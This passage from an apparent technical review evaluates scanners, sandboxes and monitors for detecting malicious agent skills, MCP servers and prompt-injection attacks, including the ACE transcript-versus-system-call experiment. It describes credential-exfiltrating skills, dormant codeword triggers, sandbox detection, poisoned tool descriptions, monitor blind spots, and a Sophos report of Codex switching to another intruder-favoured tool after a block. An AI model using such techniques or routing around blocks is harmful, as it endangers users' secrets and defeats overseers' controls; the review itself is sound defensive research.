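Results on the held-out advisories were close to those on the earlier ones, which is good evidence that the rules were not just fitted to known flaws. Command injection, where an attacker gets the program to run unintended commands, was among the exceptions. CodeQL with CLAWAUDIT detected 18 of the 20 earlier advisories of this type, but only 6 of the 10 held-out ones.

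The rules worked best on flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code, such as following a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) without checking where it leads. Semgrep Pro alone found none of the 15 such advisories in the full benchmark, but it found 13 with CLAWAUDIT.

Other flaws are omissions. In April, GitLab (2026) published an advisory saying that OpenClaw's list of forbidden build-tool settings lacked several that could let an attacker influence the commands OpenClaw ran. Zhang and colleagues say that the vulnerable code in such cases looks the same as correct code, and a scanner can't tell them apart without a specification of what the list should contain. Yet CodeQL with CLAWAUDIT was credited with detecting 8 of the 16 advisories about incomplete lists, so some of those detections were probably unrelated findings in the same files.

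The same problem could inflate CLAWAUDIT's overall results, because rules that produce more warnings are more likely to flag the right file by accident. On a full version of OpenClaw from June, those of CodeQL's own queries that finished running produced 216 findings. With CLAWAUDIT, the total was 3,756. Scanning the repaired files too could measure the effect, since a warning that remains after the fix may be unrelated to the flaw, but the benchmark doesn't include this comparison.

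CLAWAUDIT also raises many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 findings from each tool on the June version, and only 6 of the 50 (12%) were correct. "Correct" meant only that the code matched the problem the rule describes, and one person made all the judgements.

Precision across all findings may be even lower. The sample was spread over many rules, so it overrepresented rules that seldom fire. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, while three broad rules that often fire produced none. A team with little time could start with the narrow rules, though it would probably find fewer of the flaws in the benchmark.

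Companies that use AI to analyse code have also found real flaws in OpenClaw. AISLE says its system found 15 of the first 73 flaws OpenClaw disclosed. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw vulnerabilities exposed by AI-powered code scanner* reports six more from Endor Labs, whose tool traces untrusted data through the program. These counts don't show what share of all the flaws in the code each tool found, or how many false alarms people had to read.

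### Agent Audit

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner mainly for Python agents. The scanner treats function inputs and the model's replies as untrusted, then follows them within a function to see whether they reach a dangerous operation. It also checks the settings files that connect agents to MCP servers for passwords, unverified servers and access to too many folders.

The scanner gives each finding a confidence score. A dangerous operation starts at 0.90 in a function that the model can call as a tool, and at 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the code appears to clean the input, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.20. That would lower 0.90 to 0.18, below the 0.30 cutoff under which the scanner hides findings. This reduces false alarms, but the scanner also counts checking the input's type as cleaning. Confirming that an input is text doesn't make it safe to run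 as a command, so the scanner could hide a real flaw.

Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested Agent Audit on 22 samples with 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, both without false alarms. Earlier tests of code checkers on skills showed a similar gap. The paper's figures for Bandit add up to only 37 flaws, with no explanation for the other five.

| | CLAWAUDIT | Agent Audit |
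|---|---|---|
| Code | JavaScript and TypeScript | Mainly Python, plus MCP settings files |
| How it recognises untrusted data | Mostly by variable names | By source, followed within one function |
| Test | 217 held-out advisories | 22 samples with 42 flaws |
| What counts as a detection | Any finding in a file the fix changed | A finding that matches the flaw's file and line |
| Recall | 66.8% with Semgrep, 75.1% with CodeQL | 95.2% |
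| Precision | 12% of 50 findings in a full program | 87% of 46 findings in the test samples |

Agent Audit's higher figures don't show that it's the better scanner. Its test matches findings to flaws more strictly, but the samples are few, and the researchers chose them for their own tool and describe no held-out set. Ten of the 42 flaws were in MCP settings, which Agent Audit has special rules for and Semgrep doesn't check. Agent Audit's precision was also measured on samples full of flaws, while CLAWAUDIT's was measured on a large working program.

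Agent Audit is also poorly suited to OpenClaw because OpenClaw is written in TypeScript. It only searches TypeScript code for text patterns and doesn't track how data moves through the code. Both flaws it missed were in a sample of TypeScript and Markdown files.

### Using the rules on other runtimes

Zhang and colleagues expect many of CLAWAUDIT's rules to work on other agents, but they tested only OpenClaw. They used held-out later advisories to test the rules on new flaws, but these were in the same program and often written by the same developers with the same habits. The test therefore doesn't show how well the rules would work on other developers' code.

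The most obvious difficulty is that the rules depend on names. If another runtime calls its working folder "base", the rule for CVE-2026-27001 won't match it. If its developers clean the path with a function the rule doesn't include, the rule may flag safe code. Relying on names can also cause a query to miss unsafe code. One CodeQL query looks for file paths built from untrusted input, but it reports nothing if the same function contains any call to startsWith, a common text operation that may be checking something else.

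Runtimes also differ in what they trust. OpenClaw generally trusts installed plugins, so its advisories cover a plugin's actions only when they cross a separate boundary, such as the sandbox. In a runtime that treats plugins as untrusted, more of their actions would count as flaws, and OpenClaw's history would provide few examples for writing rules about those flaws.

The rules are most likely to carry over to products built from OpenClaw's code. 360's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* reports that OpenClaw's weaknesses spread to these products, and it treats independently developed agents separately.

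Another option is to derive checks from a shared standard instead of one project's mistakes. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, checked the ten official MCP software kits, each in a different programming language, against the protocol's 275 clauses. Their tool converts each kit's code into the same format, a list of function calls and the conditions for running them. A language model then checks whether the code implements each clause. For example, the tool found that the Python kit doesn't automatically notify an agent when a server's tools change, while the TypeScript kit does.

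The researchers checked 20 reported omissions from each kit. Between 65% and 100% were correct, depending on the kit, with an average of about 86%. A correct report means that a clause was missing, but most of the missing clauses were optional, so an omission isn't always a security flaw. The method also requires a written standard that every program is supposed to follow. MCP provides one for messages between agents and servers, but a scanner couldn't use it to determine which users or plugins a particular runtime should trust.

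## SkillDetonate: running a skill in a sandbox before installing it

Most of the tools described so far read code or text without running it. SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues built, has an agent use a skill in a sandbox and monitors what happens. An attacker can word an instruction to steal a password in many ways, but the theft always requires reading the password and sending it somewhere. Installing malware likewise requires writing or running a program.

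A run also connects steps that look harmless separately. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script. The script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server. Backing up a file is reasonable, and many legitimate scripts upload files, but a monitor would record the user's presentation going to an unknown server. It wouldn't show whether the user had agreed to that, so someone still has to decide which destinations are acceptable. (The server's name contains "skillject", also the name of a research benchmark, so this skill may be a researcher's test sample.)

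### How SkillDetonate works

SkillDetonate gives the skill to an ordinary agent in an isolated container. The standard setup uses the OpenCode agent with a DeepSeek model. The agent follows the skill as a victim's agent would, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records which files the agent reads and writes, which programs it starts and which connections it opens. SkillDetonate bases its verdict on these records, not on the agent's assessment of the skill.

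Some skills write new instructions while they run, so a scanner that reads the files before installation can't detect those instructions. SkillDetonate treats every file that a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If a new file looks like instructions (a Markdown file, for example), SkillDetonate passes its contents to the agent in the same session, and the agent follows them too.

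SkillDetonate also controls what the agent finds when it opens a file. The skill's own files open normally. A sensitive file, such as a login key, returns a marker like "#data1" instead of its contents, and any other file appears not to exist. SkillDetonate can then trace the marker without exposing a real secret.

Suppose a skill has the agent read a login key, compress it and send it to a server. The model sees only the marker "#data1" in place of the key, so if it later writes a command containing that marker, the value must have come from the key. When a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file the program writes afterwards, and then any program that reads those files. Compression and encryption don't break this trail because it follows files and programs rather than bytes. If a program encodes and sends data without saving a file, SkillDetonate tracks the values inside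 the program.

SkillDetonate reports a theft if marked data reaches a connection to a destination outside a trusted list. It doesn't need to decrypt the traffic to do this. Under a separate rule for changes to the computer, the agent may write only to approved folders after reading the skill, and SkillDetonate reports any program that the skill installs or runs from an untrusted source.

Whoever runs the test chooses the sensitive files, approved folders and trusted destinations. A confidential presentation gets a marker only if someone has listed it as sensitive.

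Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate's main parts by removing them. Removing the markers barely changed detection but raised false alarms from 2% to 16%, because any skill that touched a sensitive file or the network could be mistaken for one that steals data. Removing the step that follows new instructions cut detection of skills that relied on such instructions from 95% to 30%.

### Detection on synthetic and real skills

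The synthetic test used SkillJect, a benchmark of 150 skills with planted malicious instructions. Ji and colleagues tested the original skills and two disguised versions of each, and SkillDetonate caught 97% on average. It caught 89% when they disguised the skills with another team's method.

The real skills came from *MalSkillBench*. The table compares SkillDetonate's results on undisguised skills with those of Cisco's Skill Scanner and of the same OpenCode agent when asked whether a skill was malicious.

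| Detector | SkillJect skills caught | Real malicious skills caught | Harmless SkillJect skills flagged | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 87.6% | 2% | 153 seconds |
| Cisco's scanner | 64.0% | 98.6% | 2% | 21 seconds |
| Agent's opinion | 55.3% | 84.1% | 0% | 38 seconds |

Cisco's scanner caught more of the real skills than SkillDetonate did, but disguising them cut its detection rate to about 10%. SkillDetonate averaged 87% across all versions.

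The 87% covers only 622 of the 703 real skills, those whose harmful effect Ji and colleagues could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. They describe the result as a lower bound on recall because they dropped the other 81 for engineering reasons. But a registry would have to check those skills too, and if all 81 count as misses, detection of the undisguised skills falls to about 78%.

The real skills also vary little. According to *MalSkillBench*, 86% of the 703 use a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did. The result therefore mostly measures whether the agent in the sandbox carries out a harmful setup step.

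The false-positive rate is even less certain. The 2% average represents three false alarms on 150 harmless test items, apparently 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 were independent, the true rate could be almost 6%. Ji and colleagues tested no harmless skills from a real registry, where many skills install developer tools or contact outside services. Such skills could break SkillDetonate's rules unless someone had already approved their sources and destinations.

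Most of the missed real skills had instructions that the agent read but didn't carry out, which protects the user but leaves no harmful behavior for the test to detect. Other skills needed a working server, an access key or an account that the sandbox didn't provide, and a few ran past the 15-minute limit.

### How Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They ran only the 4,287 that had matched suspicious patterns, using a sandbox to confirm those suspicions.

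The researchers started each of these skills three to five times, with its documented commands and with inputs that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written to represent typical, unusual and hostile use. They reviewed the 762 skills that sent out a fake key, contacted an undocumented site, ran hidden code or unexpectedly used administrator rights.

Two researchers then compared each skill's behaviour with its code and documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both independently judged it at least probably malicious, and they agreed on 94.5% of the skills. Of the 762 skills, 157 (about one in five) met this standard. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as password managers and penetration-testing kits. Suspicious behaviour in a sandbox was therefore weak evidence of malice until someone checked what the skill was for.

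The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, which gives the labels some outside support. One publisher made 85 of the skills from a template that imitated different brands, so the set contains fewer than 157 separate attacks.

The paper's claimed precision of 99.6% comes from an easy test. The malicious examples came from its confirmed cases and the harmless ones from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern, so the test left out the ambiguous skills that made manual review necessary.

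It is also unclear how many malicious skills the runs missed. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and classed 93% as dormant malware that the 60-second runs had not triggered. At that rate, the unconfirmed skills would include about 3,800 malicious ones, roughly 25 times the confirmed number.

But this is hard to reconcile with their other results. The 4,130 include the 605 skills that the reviewers had examined and rejected, most of which they considered benign. The benign ones alone would make up at least 7% of the 4,130, yet only 4.9% of the sample was classed as legitimate. The researchers may have counted some skills as dormant malware because their code could do harm, without evidence that anyone intended it. The 157 are a minimum, and the study doesn't support a firm estimate of the total.

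### Running MCP servers with mcp-sec-audit

MCP servers can also be tested in a sandbox. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a tool that looks for risky capabilities such as running commands or writing files. It can search a server's code and tool descriptions for keywords. It can also run the server in a container, send it test inputs that include attempted attacks, and record its system calls. Each method produces a risk score out of 100.

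The researchers tried both on nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| Servers | Score from reading | Score from running |
|---|---|---|
| Two in Python | 15.0 and 29.0 | 34.2 and 48.5 |
| Seven in JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 to 65.3 |

Running the servers raised detection from two of the nine to all nine. Static analysis scored the other seven at zero because mcp-sec-audit can't read JavaScript, which is a missing feature, not a general limit of static analysis. The scores of the two Python servers, which both methods could examine, rose by about 19 points. The paper reports an average increase of 36.2 points across all nine, but the scores in its table give 52.2.

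The higher scores don't prove that running the servers exposed their flaws. Five JavaScript servers scored exactly 60.7, although they demonstrated different problems, including outdated packages and a misleading name, neither of which would normally appear in system calls. The tool may have been scoring behavior common to all JavaScript servers. Running a few harmless servers would have tested this, but Huang and colleagues included none, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

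The paper also reports 100% detection on poisoned tools from MCPTox, but that figure covers only samples with explicit signs of a capability. SkillDetonate found something in 367 of the 491 samples, or 74.7%. Its most common finding was the ability to write files, which many legitimate tools have, so the result isn't a detection rate for poisoning. SkillDetonate rated 92% of the samples low risk.

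*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) is closer to SkillDetonate's use of markers. Its scanner plants recognisable fake data in files, environment variables and tool inputs, runs the server, and searches the output that the server returns to the model. Any planted data in that output is direct evidence that the server passed it on, which a list of capabilities can't provide.

### What a test run can miss

Some skills cause harm only after certain requests or on certain computers. Liu and colleagues found two that stayed dormant until they received a codeword. Another downloaded a harmful program only if it ran outside working hours with administrator rights on a company's production machine. A tester can vary the inputs and imitate a real workplace, but can't try every combination. Malicious skills may also be written to detect the sandbox or persuade the agent to stop.

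Ji and colleagues suggest running a skill repeatedly with different requests and training an agent to carry out every instruction in it. Such an agent would address the largest cause of SkillDetonate's misses, but they haven't built one. Even a thorough test covers only the version tested, and a later release could behave differently, as happened with postmark-mcp.

Results can also change between scans of the same skill. Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 of their scans, which combined file analysis with sandbox runs, and got the same verdict 84% of the time.

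In a few cases, the agent also ran without the skill. It used the shell and read environment settings every time, so seeing those actions in a test doesn't show that a skill caused them. Most runs had no such comparison. SkillDetonate reduces this problem by tracing where marked data goes instead of treating every shell command as suspicious.

### The cost of testing a whole registry

SkillDetonate uses about 14,100 tokens and two and a half minutes per skill. Chen and colleagues report that static analysis can check more than 100 skills per second. The table shows how long each method would take at those speeds to check ClawHub's 67,453 skills and two larger registries, whose sizes come from Zhao and colleagues. The SkillDetonate times assume that it tests one skill at a time.

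| Registry | Skills | Static analysis | SkillDetonate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 67,453 | 11 minutes | 119 days |
| skills.sh | 963,000 | 2.7 hours | 4.7 years |
| SkillsMP | 2.27 million | 6.3 hours | 11 years |

Testing every skill on ClawHub would take little more than a day with 100 sandboxes running at once, so testing a whole registry is feasible in terms of time. But the registry would have to repeat the test for every new version, and people would have to review the results. At a 2% false-positive rate, the results for ClawHub would include about 1,300 false alarms.

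Chen and colleagues recommend static analysis for every skill, a language-model review for the roughly 2% that static analysis can't classify confidently, and a sandbox as the last layer. Sandboxing only suspicious skills saves money but loses some of the benefit, since the sandbox is most useful for skills whose files look harmless. A company that installs a dozen skills could test them all in about half an hour.

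### Observing and confining

A sandbox can record what a skill does, limit what it can do, or both. SkillDetonate mainly records. It keeps real secrets out of reach but lets programs connect directly to the internet. The open connection helps expose attacks that download their harmful part from elsewhere, but any malware can also use it during the test.

Pandey and colleagues ran their tests without open outbound access and still recorded three runs with attempted transfers that they classed as theft. Blocking connections makes a test safer, but a skill that needs to download its harmful program may then show no harmful behavior.

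*The Devil Wears Markdown* describes a more cautious test, in which Claude Opus 4.8 tries out a skill but is told to skip dangerous steps and record them. A separate group of models then judges the skill using its contents and the evidence from this trial. On 60 harmless and 80 malicious skills, adding this evidence reduced false alarms from 21 to 5 and misses from 26 to 17, and raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85.

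However, the evidence included Opus's account of instructions it had refused to follow, so some of the improvement may have come from another capable model reading the skill rather than from running it. Telling the model to skip dangerous steps also isn't a security barrier, because if it misjudges a step, only the container limits the damage.

A test sandbox no longer protects the user once the skill is installed and runs with the agent's normal access. A confining sandbox stays in place during real use. For the invoice agent, it could allow only reading from the invoice folder and connecting to the accounting system. These limits would still apply if a skill had passed every test or changed later. They wouldn't stop a skill from misusing access that the task requires, such as by entering a false total in the accounting system.

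Test runs can help administrators choose such limits. For each capability it finds, mcp-sec-audit recommends a restriction, such as giving a server only the folders it needs and making them read-only where possible. The advice is generic, and administrators have to write the settings themselves.

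## The ACE experiment: transcripts against system-call traces

SkillDetonate records system calls in a test. A monitor can also record them during real use, alongside the transcript of the agent's messages and tool calls. In September 2026, King and colleagues, from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, published an experiment on how much the system calls add to the transcript.

ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence) is a collection of 4,047 recorded agent sessions, about a third of which contain a successful attack. It also supplied the sessions for the test of Cisco's mcp-scanner. The ACE experiment tested ten detectors with the application's records alone, the system calls alone, and both together. On families of attack missing from their training examples, all ten detectors did better with the system calls than with the application's records, and seven did best with both.

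### What the two records contain

If a tampered MCP server steals a key, the system-call trace will contain calls that open the credentials file, read it, connect to an outside address, and send data there.

The transcript contains the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, but nothing that happened inside the tool, such as the copying of emails in postmark-mcp. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which presents a kernel-based monitor, describes a similar gap in application logs, which may contain no record of actions taken by scripts that an agent writes or by programs that those scripts start.

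A system-call trace records that the agent opened a document, but reveals little about whether the document contained a planted instruction.

Each ACE session ran in a new Docker container, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and Claude Code as the runtime. The agent could read and write files, run shell commands, search text and fetch web pages. In about half the sessions it also had an MCP server. The standard Linux tool strace recorded 15 types of system call, averaging about 3,500 calls per session. The researchers also saved the transcript and the manifest that each server sent at the start. They used fake credentials and sent all outside traffic to a machine in their own lab.

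A monitor has to match each system call to the agent that made it, which is difficult on a machine that runs many programs at once. King and colleagues gave every session its own container and its own recorder. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong trace. As it stands, the method doesn't cover agents that run outside a container on a shared machine or inside a code editor, such as Cursor's agent on a developer's laptop.

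### The attacks and how the researchers labelled them

ACE has 17 threat models. One covers tampered MCP servers, and the other 16 each pair a route into the agent with a goal, such as a poisoned file that gets the agent to leak credentials. The routes include web pages, retrieved documents, the agent's saved memory and the user's own request. King and colleagues also sorted the attacks into 12 types by what a monitor could observe, regardless of the route.

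A session counted as malicious only if the attack took effect. Most attack designs included a rule specifying the evidence of success, for example that a program opened the credentials file and then sent data to a certain address.

| What happened in the session | Sessions | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| No attack present | 1,225 | Harmless |
| Attack took effect | 1,358 | Malicious |
| Attack present, but the agent never used the altered tool or content | 1,002 | Harmless |
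| Agent used it, but this type of attack leaves no sign in either record | 66 | Harmless |
| Agent used it, and the expected sign did not appear | 396 | Left out |

### Three views, ten detectors and two tests

King and colleagues scored each detector with three sets of evidence: application evidence (the manifest, the user's request and the transcript), the system-call trace, and the two combined.

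Four of the detectors classify each session using 57 numbers from the trace, such as how many programs started, and 29 from the application evidence, such as the length of the tool descriptions. None of these numbers identifies a particular file or address. Two of the detectors, AdaBoost and XGBoost, combine many small decision trees. The other two, TabPFN and TabICL, are neural networks pretrained on tables of data, and they classify a new session by comparing it with labelled ones.

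The other six are language models. Three large Qwen3 models received 14 labelled sessions in the prompt as examples, without further training. King and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ACE sessions. All six read a short summary of the trace that gives the number of calls of each type, the network addresses contacted, and the names of files in the temporary folder /tmp.

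The summary worked better than the full trace. On unfamiliar attacks, a language model trained on the summary reached an AUROC of 0.836, while four other detectors that processed the individual calls reached 0.52 to 0.58, barely better than guessing.

The median session started seven programs and contacted 11 outside addresses whether or not an attack had succeeded, so either count alone does little to distinguish a typical malicious session from a harmless one. The differences appear at the extremes, where the busiest 1% of harmless sessions started at least 63 programs and the busiest 1% of malicious sessions started at least 23,453.

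In the first test, the detectors had examples of every attack type. For the second, King and colleagues grouped the 12 types into seven families, withheld one family at a time from the examples, and tested the detectors on it. The second test is closer to what a company faces when someone invents a new attack.

### Results on withheld attack families

With familiar attacks, all ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence, and XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.988. The withheld families were harder:

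| Detector | Application evidence | Trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
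| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

Adding system-call traces to application evidence improved all ten detectors. The 95% interval for the improvement, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data, was above zero for each one.

The case for adding application evidence to a trace is weaker. It clearly improved only AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and Qwen3-80B. Llama did clearly worse with both than with the trace alone, and for the other five detectors the interval for the difference included zero. King and colleagues suggest that Llama learned details of the application evidence in its training examples that didn't carry over to new attacks.

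Llama's score of 0.922 with traces alone is the highest in the table, but much of it depends on network addresses and temporary file names. When King and colleagues replaced most of these with placeholders and retrained the model, the score fell to 0.759. It fell to 0.620 when they used placeholders only in the test. Names can help with an unfamiliar attack family only if attacks in different families use similar names, or if harmless sessions have recognisable names. The researchers wrote all the attacks, so similar names across families would not be surprising, but a real attacker would choose other names.

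Without the names, Llama does about as well as XGBoost does with traces alone (0.750). The two fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models receive the same lists, and King and colleagues did not repeat the check on them, so their scores may be inflated too. XGBoost and TabPFN never receive the names, so their results with both kinds of evidence, 0.850 and 0.874, are safer estimates.

### Where each attack leaves evidence

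The scores for each attack type are averages over the ten detectors. They come from the test with familiar attacks, so they are higher than the scores on withheld attack families.

| Type of attack | Malicious sessions | Application evidence | Trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent leakage through logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
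| Injected retrieval references | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Preference manipulation | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

In silent leakage through logging, a tool does what the agent asked, but it also reads a credentials file and copies the contents into a log. The agent does not request the copy or see any sign of it, so the transcript matches that of a harmless session, but the trace includes the extra file access. The detectors therefore did little better than guess from application evidence and were nearly perfect with traces.

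Some logging attacks do appear in the agent's tool-call record. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes one in which a poisoned tool description gets the agent to finish the user's task and then call the attacker's logging tool. The user receives much the same answer as usual, but the record includes the extra call, so someone who checked the record could find the attack without a system-call trace.

Transcripts show only some direct reads of credentials. When the agent opens the credentials file with its own file reader, the call appears in both the transcript and the system-call trace, but when a tampered server opens it, the access appears only in the trace.

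Injected retrieval references reverse the pattern. An attacker plants text in one of the reference documents the agent searches. The harm is in that text, which the agent may repeat to the user or follow. At the operating-system level, the agent opens a document and produces an answer, as it would in a harmless session. Detectors using traces still scored 0.703, better than guessing. The paper doesn't explain what they found in the traces, and it may have been a side effect of how the researchers set up these sessions.

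In preference manipulation, planted text steers the agent's choices, for example towards a more permissive way of working. It is the only one of the 12 attack types for which neither transcripts nor system-call traces alone reached 0.75, the level that King and colleagues treat as acceptable. Using both raised the score to 0.834, probably because each is ambiguous alone. Legitimate tool descriptions often include advice about which tool to prefer, and an agent may have good reasons to run additional commands. A detector with both records can check whether unusual advice came with unusual activity. But there were only 29 malicious sessions of this type, so the improvement needs confirmation on a larger set.

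Transcripts and system-call traces together scored above 0.75 for all 12 attack types. A company that doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has a reason to keep both, even though one alone is enough for some attacks.

### Why Falco flagged every session

Falco is a widely used open-source program that monitors system calls on Linux machines and raises an alert when they match a rule. King and colleagues converted its default rules to run on ACE's traces. At least one rule fired in every session, so Falco had 100% recall and a 100% false-positive rate. Ranking the sessions by how many different rules fired barely helped: the AUROC was 0.565 in the first test and 0.572 in the second.

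The rules suit servers that run the same few programs for months. On such a server, a new command shell may mean an intruder has broken in, but Claude Code starts a shell whenever the agent runs a command. It also opens system files, such as the list of user accounts, and writes hidden temporary files. The rule about shells fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones.

Two rules were slightly more useful. One detects connections to unusual ports and fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones. The other fired in 2.7% of malicious sessions and no harmless ones, but it detects internet addresses reserved for testing, which the researchers used in place of real attackers' servers.

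A working installation might do better than this. According to Falco's *Default Rules*, the program loads only its stable rules unless an administrator adds more, and the pack of about 100 rules that King and colleagues describe may include some rules outside that set. Administrators can also add exceptions. Falco's rule about scheduled jobs, for example, skips any job that an administrator has listed as known. An exception for Claude Code's shells would remove most of the false alarms from that rule, but it would also hide the commands of a hijacked agent, which run in the same shells.

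The problem also occurs on Windows. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of June alerts from Windows computers where people used coding agents. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56% of the blocked activity, counted by computer. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that intruders often use for downloads. After Sophos blocked several attempts, Codex switched to another tool that intruders favour. Sophos notes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script.

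Sophos would keep some of these rules. One common skill decrypts browser credentials so that the agent can automate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless in the case it examined, but software that decrypts saved credentials is risky whoever started it. This is excess access, and an administrator has to decide whether to allow it. Sophos sells the monitoring product and gives only percentages, so we can't tell from its data how often the rules are wrong.

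Prempti, an experimental tool from the Falco project, compares each of a coding agent's tool calls with a set of rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Grasso acknowledges in *Introducing Prempti* that the tool's main limitation is that it checks the calls an agent declares and not the system calls that follow. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives those two commands but no record of what the program does. It would therefore miss the silent logging in ACE, where the agent makes only an ordinary call to a tampered server.

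Sysdig, whose security product uses the same kind of rules as Falco, also offers detections for coding agents and says it designed them to reduce false positives. King and colleagues tested only Falco's default rules, so ACE can't show whether rules written for agents would work better.

### How the labels affect the scores

The rules for confirming an attack use only system calls for 70 of the 141 attack designs, and application evidence at least in part for another 57. The remaining 14 have no rule because the attack leaves no sign. A detector that reads traces therefore often has the same evidence the researchers used to decide the right answer.

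King and colleagues checked for this by scoring only the 239 malicious sessions whose main sign of success was at least partly in the application evidence. The five detectors that were fine-tuned models or pretrained networks for tables still did better on withheld families with traces than with application evidence. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because some of those sessions had signs in both records.

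The scores also depend on how unused attacks are labelled. A detector of harmful behaviour is right to pass a session containing a poisoned tool that the agent never calls, but a company would still want to know that the tool was there. When the researchers counted every session containing an attack as malicious, XGBoost's score with both kinds of evidence fell from 0.850 to 0.709. When they added only the sessions in which the agent used the altered tool or content but the expected sign did not appear, the score fell only to 0.830. The detectors are thus much better at recognising an attack in progress than at finding an unused one, which is a job for scanners that read files and manifests.

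Some attacks can't be detected from either the transcript or the system-call trace. A tool that returns false information may make the same system calls as one that returns correct information, and the transcript won't show that the answer is wrong. Both records also miss messages hidden in whitespace or in the timing of calls. The experiment saved each manifest only once, at the start, so it would miss a description that changed during the session.

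### Other attackers and other runtimes

Withholding an attack family tests whether a detector can handle a new type of attack, but not whether it can handle attacks written by someone else. King and colleagues wrote all the ACE attacks and did not test the detectors on anyone else's.

Another experiment suggests that this could matter a great deal. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo. None ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance. When they trained and tested one of the same detectors on AgentDojo, it reached an AUROC of 0.996. This is partly because the detectors could separate attacks from harmless sessions by superficial features of each benchmark, such as fixed strings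 in the attack text. Llama's reliance on names in ACE looks like a similar problem. However, the detectors in Abbasi et al. read tool calls, not system calls, so the result doesn't show that ACE's detectors would fail in the same way.

King and colleagues also tested a different agent. They recorded 592 sessions with Mistral's Devstral 2 model in a small runtime of their own, using 13 attack designs. They gave the detectors ACE examples of each attack family before testing them on the new sessions, so only the agent was new to the detectors.

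| Detector | Evidence | AUROC with the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Trace | 0.849 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 |

TabPFN was the best of the number-based detectors on withheld families, but it did poorly on the new runtime. King and colleagues traced this to a single number, the count of files in /tmp. Claude Code always writes some there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The new runtime keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN's training data contained no zeros, and the zeros led to wrong predictions. An update to Claude Code that moved its temporary files might cause the same failure.

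The averages also hide low scores on some attacks. Llama scored 1.000 on command injection but only 0.605 on credential theft, which probably worries most companies more.

Qwen3-80B transferred best of the four, and it was the only one not trained on ACE, though its prompt included two example sessions. Similarly, in Abbasi and colleagues' experiment, AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor trained on neither of their benchmarks, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, where the trained detectors had failed. A general model may be less accurate on familiar data but less dependent on the details of one dataset. Two experiments are not enough to establish this, and 13 attack designs are too few to justify trusting a score of 0.998.

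### False alarms when attacks are rare

In ACE, 37% of the scored sessions were malicious. A company would expect a far smaller share among its own sessions, so precision would be lower in real use, as with skill scanners. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions contained an attack, only 7.6% of the alerts from one of their detectors would be correct. That detector had an AUROC of 0.879, close to the better results on ACE's withheld families.

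King and colleagues report that XGBoost, given both transcripts and system-call traces, caught 92.2% of attacks in sessions with MCP servers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of sessions without attacks. Cisco's pattern rules did no better than chance on the same sessions. At XGBoost's rates, a company with 1,000 sessions, 20 of them attacks, would catch about 18 attacks and have to investigate about 37 false alarms. A small team could manage that, but these attacks came from families included in the training data. The paper gives no comparable rates for families withheld from training, where more misses or false alarms are likely.

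Qwen3-80B caught 73.2% of the attacks with a 7.3% false-positive rate. But it gave many sessions the same confidence score, so it could not be made only slightly stricter. With the false-positive rate limited to 5%, it caught only 0.7% of the attacks. A company should therefore test such a detector at its own alert threshold before relying on it.

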